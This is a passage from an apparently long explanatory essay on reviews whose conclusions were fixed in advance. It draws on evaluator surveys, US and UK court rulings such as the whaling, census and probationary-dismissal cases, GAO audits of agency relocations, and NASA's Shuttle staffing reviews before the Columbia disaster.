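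One British academic used a simpler rule, accepting new wording only if it agreed with the data. This works well for single sentences but can fail for a whole report, because a client could ask for ten changes that each agree with the data but together give the reader a much more favorable impression.

### What the surveys can miss

People with bad experiences may be more willing to answer a survey about pressure, and people who gave in to it may be less willing. With response rates this low, either could skew the results. If none of the American evaluators who didn't respond had ever faced pressure, the true rate would be about 16%, and if all of them had, it would be about 79%. Neither extreme is likely, but the 42% rate among respondents is a much less precise estimate than it looks.

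The LSE team left commercial researchers out of its survey after none of them replied to its early approaches. Consultants who live on contracts may find it harder to refuse a client than academics with a university post. The team found weak evidence of this when it coded published reports. It rated 58% of consultants' reports as favourable to the policy, compared with 52% of academics', but the difference was not statistically significant.

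The answers also depend on what respondents are willing to admit and able to notice. Academics' reputations rest partly on appearing to resist interference, as the LSE team acknowledged, while a thin-skinned evaluator may describe fair criticism as pressure. In the laboratory, advisers underestimated how much their role had shifted their judgment, and a questionnaire can't detect a bias that respondents don't know they have. Morris and Cohn (1993), in *Program Evaluators and Ethical Challenges*, found that evaluators who reported ethical problems differed in experience and professional discipline from those who said they had never met one. Those who reported none may have had easier clients or not recognised the problems.

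A reviewer may truthfully report no pressure because the client is scrupulous, or because the reviewer always writes what the client wants and so gives the client no reason to ask for changes. The LSE team looked for this docility by comparing newcomers with experienced contractors, expecting departments to leave docile researchers alone once they trusted them. Among academics with more than five government contracts, 84% had not felt excessive contact from officials, compared with 71% of those on their first contract. The difference is in the direction expected if docility were common, but it could easily be due to chance.

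## Court rulings and government audits of decisions made first

Courts and audit offices can work from contracts, emails and memos instead of relying on what reviewers say in a survey. The dates on these documents often show whether officials had committed themselves before reviewers reported. The best-developed rules come from administrative law, which governs how public bodies reach decisions. Judges in these cases ask whether officials had the power to make a decision, followed the required steps and gave honest reasons, but rarely whether the decision was wise.

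### A promise to support whaling

Under the National Environmental Policy Act, American federal agencies must study the environmental effects of a major project before going ahead. An agency can start with a short study, an environmental assessment. If it finds significant effects, it must write a much longer impact statement. Otherwise it can proceed. Regulations under the act barred agencies from using these studies to justify decisions they had already made.

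The leading case on that rule is *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Makah, a tribe in Washington State with a treaty right to hunt whales, had stopped whaling in the 1920s because commercial whaling had nearly wiped out the gray whale. In 1995, after the species had recovered, the tribe asked the government to help it get a quota of up to five whales a year from the International Whaling Commission. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) signed an agreement to propose the quota once the tribe had documented its need.

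NOAA had not begun an environmental assessment. It promised one in July 1997, after a lawyer for two animal protection groups complained, and sent out a draft 28 days later. On 13 October it signed a second agreement with the tribe. On 17 October it issued the final assessment, which found no significant impact. The Whaling Commission met the next day.

The judges ruled two to one that the assessment came too late because NOAA had already made an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources" by signing the 1996 agreement. If the assessment had found serious harm, NOAA might have had to break a contract. The judges pointed out that NOAA could have made its promise conditional on the environmental findings. They also said that an agency may have a preferred plan before it starts a study.

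Judge Andrew Kleinfeld dissented because nobody on the court had found anything wrong with the assessment itself. He thought agencies order these studies because they already want to do something. If courts punish any written sign of a preference, he warned, officials will move their preferences into "the land of winks and nods" and pick authors they can count on. He also denied that the contract was irreversible. The tribe still needed the Whaling Commission's approval and new NOAA regulations before it could hunt, and the second agreement no longer obliged NOAA to issue them. In his view, the studies were useful mainly because they gave opponents and Congress the information to defeat a plan.

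The majority told NOAA to start again, and to prove that the new assessment was objective if anyone challenged it. NOAA then considered four options, but said its objective was to accommodate the tribe's treaty rights "to the fullest extent possible" without threatening the whale population. In December 2002, in *Anderson v. Evans*, the Ninth Circuit rejected this assessment too, this time for its content. It had not adequately examined the effect on local whales or the precedent the hunt could set, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribe Dealt Legal Setback on Whaling* (2002). The majority therefore had reason to doubt that a committed agency would do better the second time, but the judges in *Anderson* found the gaps by reading the assessment, as Kleinfeld had recommended.

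### When a "done deal" is not a commitment

The Tenth Circuit, another appeals court, set out a stricter test in *Forest Guardians v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2010). The Fish and Wildlife Service wanted to release captive-bred aplomado falcons in New Mexico under a rule that would reduce the species' legal protection there. The Peregrine Fund, a conservation group, had bred the falcons. Forest Guardians, an environmental group, alleged that the Fund had refused to supply them unless the Service adopted the rule. If so, the environmental assessment would have been a formality.

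In the *Forest Guardians* emails, one biologist called the rule "a done deal" and wrote that the Service had proposed it only to placate the Fund. A biologist at the Fund wrote that the Service had "promised" the outcome. The Service had also signed a grant agreement with the Fund before finishing the assessment, and the grant could increase if the rule was adopted.

The judges decided this was not enough. They wrote that an agency predetermines a review only if, before completing the analysis, it irreversibly commits itself to a plan that depends on the analysis coming out a certain way. Emails count only if they reflect a commitment by people with the authority to bind the agency. The grant agreement didn't bind the Service either, because it also set out what the Fund would do if there were no rule. The Service had compared five options, including doing nothing.

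The judges compared the falcon case with earlier ones, which together give a fair idea of what counts.

| Evidence | Did it show a commitment? |
|---|---|
| NOAA's signed promise to seek a whaling quota | Yes |
| A highway consultant's contract to deliver a finding of no significant impact by a set date | Yes |
| A senior official's announcement, before the study was complete, that the agency would ban snowmobiles from Yellowstone | Yes |
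| Air Force agreements that would take effect only after the study | No |
| Emails calling the falcon rule "a done deal" | No |
| A grant that could grow if the Service adopted the falcon rule | No |

The highway contract is the clearest rubber stamp of the six, since the consultant had agreed to the answer before doing the work.

Courts also disagree about where to look for evidence that an agency had already made its decision. The Fourth Circuit held in 2005 that judges should generally read only the environmental study, because it feared that searching emails for motives would discourage officials from debating frankly or writing anything down. The Tenth Circuit replied that a study can look sound even when the agency has already committed itself. It thought its strict test would protect frank debate, because one scientist's angry email could never prove such a commitment.

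Courts using a test this strict will seldom fault an agency that was open to persuasion, but they will miss many that had already made up their minds. The same court later used it to reverse a finding against the Forest Service over a ban on road building in wild forests, according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers. A manager who had told everyone that a staffing cut was settled, but had signed nothing, would probably pass. The standard may be right for judges, who can cancel a whole project, but it is too lenient for a reader deciding how much weight to give a review. The rule's future is also less certain because the White House council that wrote the regulations withdrew them in 2025.

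### Consulting with a closed mind

A complainant has to prove less under English law. A public body can lose a case because it consulted people after making up its mind, even if it had signed no contract. The rule comes from *Gunning*, a 1985 case in which a judge cancelled Brent council's decision to close two schools because of how it had consulted parents (UK Human Rights Blog, *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court*, 2014).

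In *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court endorsed the four *Gunning* requirements. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage. It must explain them well enough for people to respond intelligently, allow enough time for responses, and conscientiously take the responses into account before deciding.

The government had cut Haringey council's funding for council tax relief, a discount for poorer residents, and the council proposed to pass the cut on to claimants. Its consultation questionnaire asked how to share out the reduction but did not mention that the council could instead raise council tax, spend less on services or use its reserves. Only about 20 of the 1,287 responses alluded to other ways of covering the shortfall. The judges unanimously found the consultation unlawful because people needed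 to know what the alternatives were and why the council had rejected them. A staffing review that asks which eight posts to cut has the same defect if nobody has yet shown that eight posts should go.

A case about fracking dealt more directly with a decision already made. In 2018 the government consulted on a revised planning policy that told local authorities to recognise the benefits of onshore oil and gas. *Consultation* (Goudie, 2019) reports that the minister had no intention of changing the substance of the policy, so the judge found that the proposals were not at a formative stage. Campaigners had sent in evidence that gas from fracking was worse for the climate than the minister believed, and nobody had considered it. The government argued that it was only moving an existing policy into a new document. According to Lockley (2019), the judge replied that no reasonable reader would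 have understood the consultation to be so narrow. The consultation might have been easier to defend if the minister had said openly that the policy itself was not up for discussion.

Winning these cases did not guarantee a new consultation. The Supreme Court declined to make Haringey consult again because it thought that would be disproportionate. The fracking judge struck out the disputed paragraph but later ruled that the government did not have to hold a new consultation, according to DrillOrDrop's *Court rules against new government consultation on fracking policy* (2019). In 2025 the Court of Appeal held that a public body does not always trigger the *Gunning* requirements when it voluntarily asks an interested party for its views, as the Administrative Court Blog's *Seeking views on “sufficiently crystallised” proposals will not always engage Gunning requirements* (2025) reports. This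 limit is sensible in one respect, since officials who feared a lawsuit every time they asked for an opinion would ask less often.

### The census question

Officials can also decide first and then find someone to supply the reason. In March 2018 the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the question to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Opponents feared that immigrants would avoid the census and that their areas would lose seats in Congress.

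The documents showed a different order of events. Ross had begun looking into the question soon after taking office in early 2017, with no sign that he was considering voting rights. His staff asked the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department to request it, but neither did. They then approached the Attorney General's office, and the Justice Department made the formal request in December 2017. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

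In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census "seems to have been contrived". Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that officials may take office with policies in mind and look for legal support for them, and held that the evidence before Ross could have justified the question. But Ross had not given his real reason, and courts cannot properly review a decision without it. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the court had never before overturned a decision only because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation.

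The judges sent the matter back to the Commerce Department, which could in principle have chosen the same policy again with an honest explanation. But the administration ran out of time and printed the census forms without the question. The case also shows why the sequence of requests is worth checking in a staffing review. If a finance director asks three departments to request a review of the safety team and the third agrees, that department's request is poor evidence that anyone in it saw a problem.

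### Dismissals "based on your performance"

In less than a month in early 2025, federal agencies dismissed 25,406 probationary employees, most of them in their first year in a job. Many of the dismissal letters cited performance. In September Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, had unlawfully ordered the dismissals and supplied a false reason for them (*American Federation of Government Employees v. United States Office of Personnel Management*, 2025).

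OPM had asked every agency for a list of its probationary staff on 20 January. In mid-February it told agencies to dismiss, within days, those who were not "mission-critical", and attached a template letter informing each employee that the agency had made its finding "based on your performance". OPM told agencies they had to cite poor performance or conduct, even if no earlier appraisal had mentioned it. Alsup found no reference in the government's documents to a performance problem with anyone dismissed under the directive, so as far as those documents show, nobody had carried out the assessment the letters cited.

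The government argued that OPM had only offered guidance and each agency had made its own decisions. It pointed out that the Justice Department had kept all its probationary staff, that OPM had also advised agencies in 2023 to use the probationary period to remove unsuitable people, and that there was no proof the template was compulsory. It added that OPM was helping agencies carry out the president's policy of shrinking the workforce.

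Alsup used the emails to answer these points. The 2023 advice had not set a deadline for dismissals, required daily lists or supplied a reason to put in the letter. The Justice Department had kept its staff by getting OPM exemptions. The National Transportation Safety Board told OPM in January that it had decided to keep all 20 of its probationary employees. An OPM adviser replied, "Fine to exempt them," only after the board wrote again in February to explain that 13 of them were working on a fatal air collision in Washington. Managers at the National Science Foundation told staff that they had chosen to keep everyone, but OPM had overruled them.

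The government chose which documents to give the court, and Alsup called the selection "a sham". The government left out OPM's refusals to exempt people, then argued that the documents showed no refusals. It also included an email, written five days after the lawsuit began, that described OPM's role in terms that suited the defence. The unions and other plaintiffs did not press the point, so Alsup decided the case on the government's selection. His finding about the order is stronger because even documents chosen by the defence supported it.

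The dismissed employees did not get their jobs back, because the Supreme Court had already suspended an earlier order to reinstate some of them and Alsup thought too much had changed by September. He barred OPM from ordering other agencies to dismiss people. Agencies also had to correct personnel files to show that the dismissals were not for performance or conduct, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. That correction had some value, since Alsup had said in April that the false finding would harm each employee for the rest of their working life (Bloomberg Government, *Performance-Based Federal Worker Layoffs a ‘Sham’ Judge Rules*, 2025). But agencies could still dismiss the same people if they made the decision themselves, did not use the template and followed the law.

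*25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the government appealed and told the Ninth Circuit in August 2026 that OPM had acted within its powers, that Alsup had no jurisdiction and that the workers were "simply out of luck". The workers could lose on jurisdiction even if everyone accepts Alsup's account of what happened. *Fired DHS, Interior probationary workers challenge MSPB ruling* (Doubleday, 2026) reports that the board that hears federal employment appeals decided it had no jurisdiction over the dismissals of probationary staff from two departments, and that those staff took their case to another appeals court in July.

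### Thirteen thousand awards in five weeks

In the dispute over foreign aid, officials said they had completed a review, but aid groups did not believe them. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid so that officials could assess each programme. The State Department soon froze almost all foreign aid. Aid groups sued, and on 13 February Judge Amir Ali, of the federal district court in Washington, temporarily blocked the blanket freeze.

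On 26 February the government told Ali that the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, had finished an individual review of the awards. The government was ending nearly 5,800 US Agency for International Development awards and keeping about 500, and ending about 4,100 State Department awards and keeping about 2,700. Even if officials had worked every day since the president's order, they would have had to make about 350 decisions a day to cover these roughly 13,100 awards.

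The aid groups argued that nobody could have examined so many awards properly in that time, and that the cancellations continued the freeze under another name. The government replied that it had considered each award, that its contracts allowed it to cancel, and that courts should not second-guess foreign policy. Speed alone doesn't prove the aid groups right, because officials who have decided to stop funding a type of project can reject an award of that type in a minute. But a review that quick can do little more than apply a policy, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a particular clinic or food programme was working.

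In March Ali found that the original freeze was probably unlawful because the government had not explained why it needed to stop all the aid to review it. He ordered payment for work already done, but did not restore the awards that officials had cancelled after the later review. An appeals court overturned part of his order in August, ruling that the aid groups had no right to bring that claim. In September the Supreme Court allowed the administration to withhold about $4 billion. The appeals concerned who could sue and who controls the money, and did not settle how carefully anyone had read the 13,100 awards.

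The two disputes of 2025 left very different evidence. The OPM emails show who gave the order and what reason agencies had to state. In the aid case, the clearest evidence of haste is arithmetic, which a judge could accept without knowing what the reviewers had looked at. Working notes on even a small random sample of awards would have helped both sides, especially the government if the review was genuine.

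### Moving two research agencies

Audit offices can examine decisions that no court has ruled on and assess the quality of the analysis behind them. The GAO did this with the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, which studies farming and food, and its National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which funds research at universities.

In August 2018 the Agriculture Secretary, Sonny Perdue, announced that most staff of the Economic Research Service and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture would leave the Washington area. The department then invited bids from possible locations and hired the consultants Ernst & Young to help compare them. In June 2019 Perdue chose the Kansas City region, and the department published an analysis projecting savings of about $300 million over 15 years. Because this analysis came ten months after the decision to leave Washington, it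 could help the department choose between cities but was a poor way to decide whether to move at all.

The GAO concluded in 2022 that the department had not fully followed an evidence-based approach. The department's estimate of savings had left out important costs, including those of losing experienced staff and disrupting their work. These costs were foreseeable because a thousand-mile move gives people a strong reason to resign. In July 2019 the department reported that 145 employees had agreed to move and 250 had declined or not replied, so about 63% of the posts were likely to need new people.

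A later GAO report found that after the move, the Economic Research Service produced fewer key reports and the institute took longer to process grants. Staff numbers and output had largely recovered by 2021, though most of the staff were new and had less experience. The department had argued that Kansas City would be cheaper, closer to farmers and a good place to recruit, and the recovery supports the claim about recruiting. But the department had also given the savings as a reason for the move, and the GAO's criticism of how it calculated them still applies even though the posts were refilled.

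In July 2019 the Interior Department announced that it would move the headquarters of the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land in the West, to Grand Junction, Colorado, and other Washington posts to offices across the West. Of the 328 employees affected, 287 left or found other jobs and 41 moved, three of them to Grand Junction. The Government Accountability Office found that the bureau had not substantially followed the usual good practices for a reorganisation. The next administration moved the headquarters back to Washington in 2021.

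Both departments had a reasonable argument for putting staff near the people they served. The two cases also show that a staffing analysis can mislead even if every figure in it is accurate, because a move or a cut will usually appear to save money if the analysis counts salaries and rent but not the people who resign. Perdue announced the move before seeing an analysis, but neither that timing nor the GAO's reports prove that he would have gone ahead whatever the analysis found.

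### Comparisons that private finance had to win

From the 1990s, British public bodies paid private companies to finance, build and maintain hospitals, schools and roads, under a policy called the Private Finance Initiative. The public body typically paid an annual charge for 25 years or more. To get approval, it had to compare the private bid with a "public sector comparator", an estimate of what the same project would cost if the government built it.

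Managers often believed that they could have a privately financed hospital or none, because there was little public money for building. In 2002 Jeremy Colman, a senior official at the National Audit Office, told the *Financial Times* that a project would not go ahead if the answer came out wrong, and so "the answer doesn't come out wrong very often". He called some of the calculations "pseudo-scientific mumbo-jumbo".

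A small adjustment could reverse the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose the government could build a hospital now for £95 million, while a private company would charge £8 million a year for 25 years. Future payments count for less than payments today, and until 2003 the Treasury discounted them at 6% a year. At that rate the private deal costs about £102 million in today's money, so the public option is about £7 million cheaper. Now suppose the hospital's advisers add £10 million to the public option for likely delays and overspending. This is the least certain figure in the comparison, but it raises the cost of the public option to £105 million and makes the private deal cheaper.

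The discount rate matters even more. The Treasury cut it to 3.5% in 2003. At that rate, the cost of the private deal in this example rises to about £132 million, and the advisers would have to add £37 million for risk to get the same answer.

Adding an allowance for risk was legitimate. A National Audit Office survey published in 2003 found that 22% of privately financed building projects had cost the public sector more than the contract price, while an earlier government survey had found 73% for conventional projects. The two groups were not matched, so the gap may overstate the advantage of private finance, but public building projects clearly did overrun. However, advisers could set the risk allowance after seeing how large it needed to be. In 2011 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the comparisons for relying on assumptions that favoured private finance. Fixing the allowance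 before opening the bids would have removed much of the advisers' freedom to adjust it, at almost no cost.

### Cases that never reach a judge or an auditor

Court records are good evidence of the order of events. NOAA's agreement and its assessment are both dated, so no later explanation can change which came first. But the public body usually assembles the documents. Alsup noted that people who want to add documents must produce "clear evidence" that something is missing, which is hard to do when only the agency knows what it has. In the whaling case, NOAA supplied 172 documents, 17 of them partly blacked out, and the plaintiffs learned through a freedom of information request that there were more.

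Disputed cases are also a poor sample of all decisions. As an invented example, suppose officials predetermined 100 of 1,000 reviews, and opponents sued over 20% of those and 2% of the rest. The courts would then hear 20 predetermined cases and 18 others. Someone who read only the court records would think that over half of all reviews were predetermined, when the true figure is 10%, and would miss the 80 predetermined reviews that never reached court. Lawsuits also need someone with money, legal standing and a reason to be suspicious. National campaign groups take an interest in a whale hunt, but probably not in the loss of two inspectors from a regional office.

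*Auditing Executive Discretion* (Cuellar 2006) proposes that an independent body closely review samples of the decisions by American officials that courts examine rarely or only lightly, and publish the results. Sampling would avoid the distorted picture that lawsuits give and would cost much less than reviewing every decision closely. Cuellar found that existing audit offices almost never did such reviews, partly because they define their role narrowly and partly because politicians have reasons to undermine such audits. The GAO's work on the relocations was thorough, but it examined moves that were already controversial.

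Random samples would still depend on what officials had written down. Kleinfeld's warning about winks and nods applies here too, because officials learn to use the telephone when courts rely on emails as evidence. OPM gave some of its instructions in calls with agencies, and Alsup could not find out how many calls there were. An OPM adviser decided not to send agencies "anything more formal" about which groups they might exempt.

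## Two inquiries into safety staffing: the Space Shuttle and Mid Staffordshire hospital

Inquiries held after a disaster can fill some of the gaps in the written record, because investigators can question the people who made the decisions as well as read their memos. One followed the loss of the Space Shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Two more examined Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands, where patients had suffered years of neglect. NASA and the hospital had both cut staff to save money, and reviewers had reported serious staffing problems at each before the inquiries began.

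### A review asked to find savings

In January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. NASA responded by adding many layers of safety inspection. By the early 1990s its budget was flat, it wanted to build a space station, and the Shuttle was its most expensive programme. In November 1994 NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, asked Christopher Kraft, a former director of the Johnson Space Center, to lead an outside team and find ways to "significantly reduce operating costs".

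NASA's *Report of the Space Shuttle Management Independent Review Team* (1995), usually called the Kraft report, described the Shuttle as "about as safe as today's technology will provide". The team recommended handing daily operations to one contractor, making few further design changes, and shrinking the safety and quality organisation. That organisation may have had as many as 4,000 people and cost more than $350 million.

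Kraft's team had a serious argument for fewer checks. When several people inspect the same part, each may rely on the others and nobody feels fully responsible, which the team thought might be making the Shuttle less safe. But the team did not estimate how many inspectors the work required, so NASA could not tell from the report when it had cut enough. The team also predicted that opponents would "hide behind" a "safety shield", which made it easier to dismiss objections before anyone had raised them.

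The members came from outside NASA, but several had held senior posts at Shuttle contractors, including Rockwell and Thiokol. They recommended choosing the new operator from among the existing contractors, without an open competition. Their experience qualified them but also tied them to the companies that stood to gain.

The team relied heavily on the Shuttle's record of more than 65 successful launches, about 41 of them since *Challenger*. A vehicle that failed once in 50 flights would complete 41 in a row about 44% of the time, so the record could not rule out a failure rate that high. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had estimated in 1989 that the Shuttle failed between one and three times per hundred flights.

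### Objections, then a contract

GAO (1995) reported in June that two outside groups, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and the consultants General Research Corporation, had worried about the pace of future cuts. Kraft's team and an internal NASA workforce review had concluded that further cuts would be safe. Congress had access to all four opinions, so this was not review shopping, but NASA's managers could still choose which advice to follow.

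GAO found no sign that the cuts up to then had harmed safety. It also pointed out that nobody can measure Shuttle safety directly, which made it hard for NASA to know how much more it could safely cut. It recommended that an independent body, such as the National Research Council, review significant future cuts for their effect on safety, and NASA agreed.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel is a group of outside experts that Congress set up after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. In May 1995 the panel said the Kraft report's claim that the Shuttle was mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". It also said that treating people with honest doubts as part of a conspiracy was "extremely callous". In August José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, wrote to President Clinton. The center had always had two engineering teams, one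 from NASA and one from the contractor, check each other's work, and Garcia warned that removing this double check would endanger the crew.

NASA's internal workforce review had concluded that the Shuttle programme could lose another 5,900 government and contractor staff without compromising safety, and NASA went ahead with those cuts in the 1996 and 1997 fiscal years. In November 1995 it chose United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Rockwell and Lockheed Martin, to run Shuttle operations. In February 1996 it moved management of the programme from Washington back to the Johnson Space Center in Houston, where it had been before *Challenger*. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme from headquarters, called the move a safety issue and resigned after Goldin overruled him.

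### What the panel was asked

NASA had already chosen the contractor, reorganised the management and set its staffing targets when the White House asked for a safety review on 22 May 1996. The president's science adviser, John Gibbons, wanted the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel to examine how well NASA was carrying out Kraft's recommendations and how they might affect safety, and he invited any other guidance. Goldin formally assigned the review to the panel on 7 June.

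The terms of reference, dated 30 May, were narrower than Gibbons's letter. They opened with praise for NASA's "tremendous progress" and listed seven subjects, several of them plans already under way. One was the "transition plan for downsizing to anticipated workforce levels". The panel was thus invited to examine how NASA would reach its targets, but not to compare those targets with keeping more people.

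The terms were otherwise generous. The panel could interview anyone it needed, within legal limits set by the contract negotiations, and NASA would supply earlier reviews, including critical ones. The panel would discuss unanswered questions with Shuttle managers before writing its findings, then brief Goldin and send its report to the White House through NASA. Between July and October its members visited the main Shuttle centres and interviewed dozens of managers, engineers and astronauts.

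The panel also asked whether the planned staffing levels were acceptable for safety, which went beyond the wording of its terms of reference. But NASA and United Space Alliance signed the operations contract on 30 September, 52 days before the panel reported.

### Approval and warnings in the same letter

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Review of Issues Associated with Safe Operation and Management* (1996) opened with a letter to Goldin, which concluded overall that streamlining had "not inadvertently created unacceptable flight or ground risks". The wording closely followed the terms of reference, which had asked for a check that the changes "do not inadvertently create unacceptable risk". The letter's next sentence pointed to a "clear need" to keep enough skilled and experienced government staff, and the letter warned that these staffing problems could increase risk in the future.

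The warnings were most specific about Kennedy, which prepared and launched the Shuttle. NASA planned to cut the centre's government workforce by 36%, from 2,266 to 1,445, by the 2000 fiscal year. Kennedy's safety and quality office would lose 40% of its government staff and all of its contractor support. The panel thought these cuts would make it "virtually impossible" for the centre to keep the skills it needed.

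The target of 1,445 also rested on an earlier review's assumption that a contractor would run most of Kennedy. NASA had dropped that idea and accepted that the Shuttle and the space station would need more people, but it left the planned cut in the centre's support staff unchanged. Kennedy's director, Jay Honeycutt, explained this in a memo in August 1996. He calculated that meeting the target would mean laying off 547 people on a single day in October 1998, and warned that it would seriously erode the centre's core engineering skills.

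Wilbur Trafton, the NASA official in charge of space flight, replied that he would adjust the targets to meet safety requirements and that "safety will not be compromised". The panel printed his assurance but wrote that NASA was going along with the cuts in the short run "in full knowledge" that they might make later problems worse.

The panel also had doubts about the new contract. It was unsure whether NASA would have enough people left to monitor the contractor. The contractor would largely choose the measures of its own performance, subject to NASA's approval, and the panel saw "little independence in this arrangement". The contractor's safety inspectors would also report to the managers whose work they inspected. Several people told the panel that NASA had missed a chance to change this, and the panel agreed, but it decided that another reorganisation might do more harm than good. If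 the panel had reported before NASA settled the contract, it could have recommended the change without requiring another reorganisation.

The panel made 22 recommendations. The most important one on staffing was that NASA should reduce the work before it reduced the workforce, so that "arbitrary employment targets" would not affect safety. The panel also recommended that Kennedy be free to revise its targets as the amount of work changed, and that NASA keep its staff physically present where contractors did critical work, resume limited hiring of young engineers, and offer larger payments to people who left voluntarily. The larger payments needed approval from Congress and the White House budget office, which had already rejected similar proposals.

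### Which fell first, the staff or the work

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's count of the people working on the Shuttle. The table shows some of those figures alongside the number of flights in each fiscal year.

| Year | Flights | Government staff | Of these, at Kennedy | Contractor staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 7 | 3,781 | 1,373 | 26,310 | 30,091 |
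| 1995 | 6 | 2,959 | 1,018 | 22,387 | 25,346 |
| 1996 | 8 | 2,596 | 932 | 21,029 | 23,625 |
| 1997 | 8 | 2,195 | 788 | 17,281 | 19,476 |
| 2000 | 4 | 1,786 | 626 | 16,065 | 17,851 |
| 2002 | 4 | 1,718 | 615 | 15,744 | 17,462 |

Over the decade the total workforce fell by 42% and government staff by 55%. The largest one-year drop came between 1996 and 1997, when the programme lost 4,149 people, or about 18% of the total. It flew eight missions in each of those years. By this measure NASA cut staff first, although the panel had recommended the opposite. The number of flights then fell by half, which must have relieved some of the pressure, but it rose to seven in 2001, when the programme had about 18,000 people.

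The number of flights is a crude measure of work, because NASA was also removing inspections and paperwork and each mission may have needed fewer people than before. The table also doesn't list safety and quality staff separately. It shows that the cuts continued despite the panel's recommendation, but not how many of the lost posts had mattered for safety.

### The warnings return

In July 1999, five seconds after *Columbia* lifted off, a damaged wire short-circuited and knocked out controllers on two of its three main engines. On the same flight, a loose pin punctured cooling tubes in an engine nozzle and caused a fuel leak. Backup systems worked and the crew returned safely. NASA then asked Henry McDonald, the director of its Ames Research Center, to lead a review by experts from NASA, industry, universities and the armed forces.

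NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) described an erosion of the processes that kept flights safe, and identified cuts in staff and resources as a major common cause. Some important technical areas were "one-deep", meaning they depended on a single person. NASA had so few specialists for a fleet-wide wiring inspection that it used quality inspectors with no wiring experience. The agency had also eliminated many of its mandatory inspection points. Most of these duplicated other checks, but the assessment team thought removing them still took away a defence against human error.

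McDonald's team was concerned that workforce problems remained even though the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had already reported similar ones. It also wanted the panel to change its members more often, to keep its perspective independent of the programme.

The team praised much, including the skill of the workforce and a large reorganisation completed without a major accident. It also recognised that hiring more people would add risk until they gained experience. Its criticism is more persuasive because of this balance and because the team reported three years before the *Columbia* disaster.

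GAO's *Space Shuttle* (2000) reached a similar conclusion that March, and added that NASA had based the cuts on optimistic assumptions about savings from combining contracts. In August GAO reported that workers were giving up leave and missing training, and that the workforce had more than twice as many people over 60 as under 30. By then NASA had ended the downsizing and begun hiring. A year later GAO found that many of the new staff still needed considerable training, and that NASA had not yet fully staffed all the areas critical to safety.

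### What the *Columbia* board concluded

On 1 February 2003 *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch and made a hole in the heat protection. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

The board traced part of that culture to the 1990s, when the Shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power. NASA kept its ambitions and cut costs mainly by reducing staff. It also contracted out some of its safety oversight. By the end of the decade, the board wrote, NASA had realised that the cuts had gone too far. Roy Bridges, who succeeded Honeycutt at Kennedy, had threatened to resign unless NASA reversed them, particularly the cuts to safety staff.

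The board did not claim that a particular missing inspector would have saved the crew. The inquiry into *Challenger* had also found NASA's safety organisation "silent", long before these cuts, so staff numbers can't have been the whole problem. A larger safety office might still have stayed silent in 2003 if managers discouraged bad news. The board called the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel "independent, but often not very influential".

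### Whether the panel was a rubber stamp

The panel's review was much closer to an approval with conditions that nobody meets than to a rubber stamp. The panel had publicly attacked the Kraft report a year earlier, and in 1996 it told the White House that one centre's staffing plan was close to unworkable and gave the figures.

Anyone defending the cuts could still quote the opening sentence as an approval and leave out the next one. The opening sentence was also in the past tense, so it could be true in November 1996 even if the cuts planned for 1998 were dangerous. The panel had answered the question in its terms of reference, but Congress and the White House also needed to know whether NASA should make the remaining cuts.

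The panel's tone was much milder in 1996 than in 1995, but the documents don't establish why. The panel may have found the contract better than it had feared, since the contractor could earn performance fees only after meeting safety requirements. The managers it interviewed also impressed it with their commitment to safety. Or it may have accepted that the main decisions were final and tried to make the best of them, as its comments on the contractor's inspectors suggest. A reviewer can do that honestly, but readers may then mistake advice on working within a decision for approval of it.

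### What would have made the warnings bind

None of the 22 recommendations set a minimum number of safety staff, gave a deadline or stated what should happen if NASA did not comply. NASA could therefore agree with all of them and continue. The panel came closest to setting a firm condition when it advised NASA to put off any decision to fly eight or nine missions a year until it had more experience with the new contract.

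It could have treated staffing the same way. For example, it could have said that the plan was acceptable until October 1998, and that Kennedy should lose no more safety staff after that until NASA had shown who would take over each of their functions. An approval with an expiry date is harder to quote selectively because its conditions are part of the conclusion.

Someone would also have had to enforce the condition. The panel could only advise, and NASA could not solve the problem alone because the White House and Congress controlled its budget. The warning would have had much more influence if the White House had promised in advance to delay the next round of cuts until the panel was satisfied. GAO's proposal for independent reviews of later cuts could have served the same purpose if each review came before the cut it examined.

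Making the panel's conditions binding would have had drawbacks. Kraft's team was right that extra checks can blur responsibility, and a panel with a veto might keep every post because nobody would blame it for caution. NASA might also have looked for more agreeable members. A middle course would have let Goldin reject the conditions only if he published his reasons and his own calculation of how many people Kennedy needed.

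### Stafford cut first and counted later

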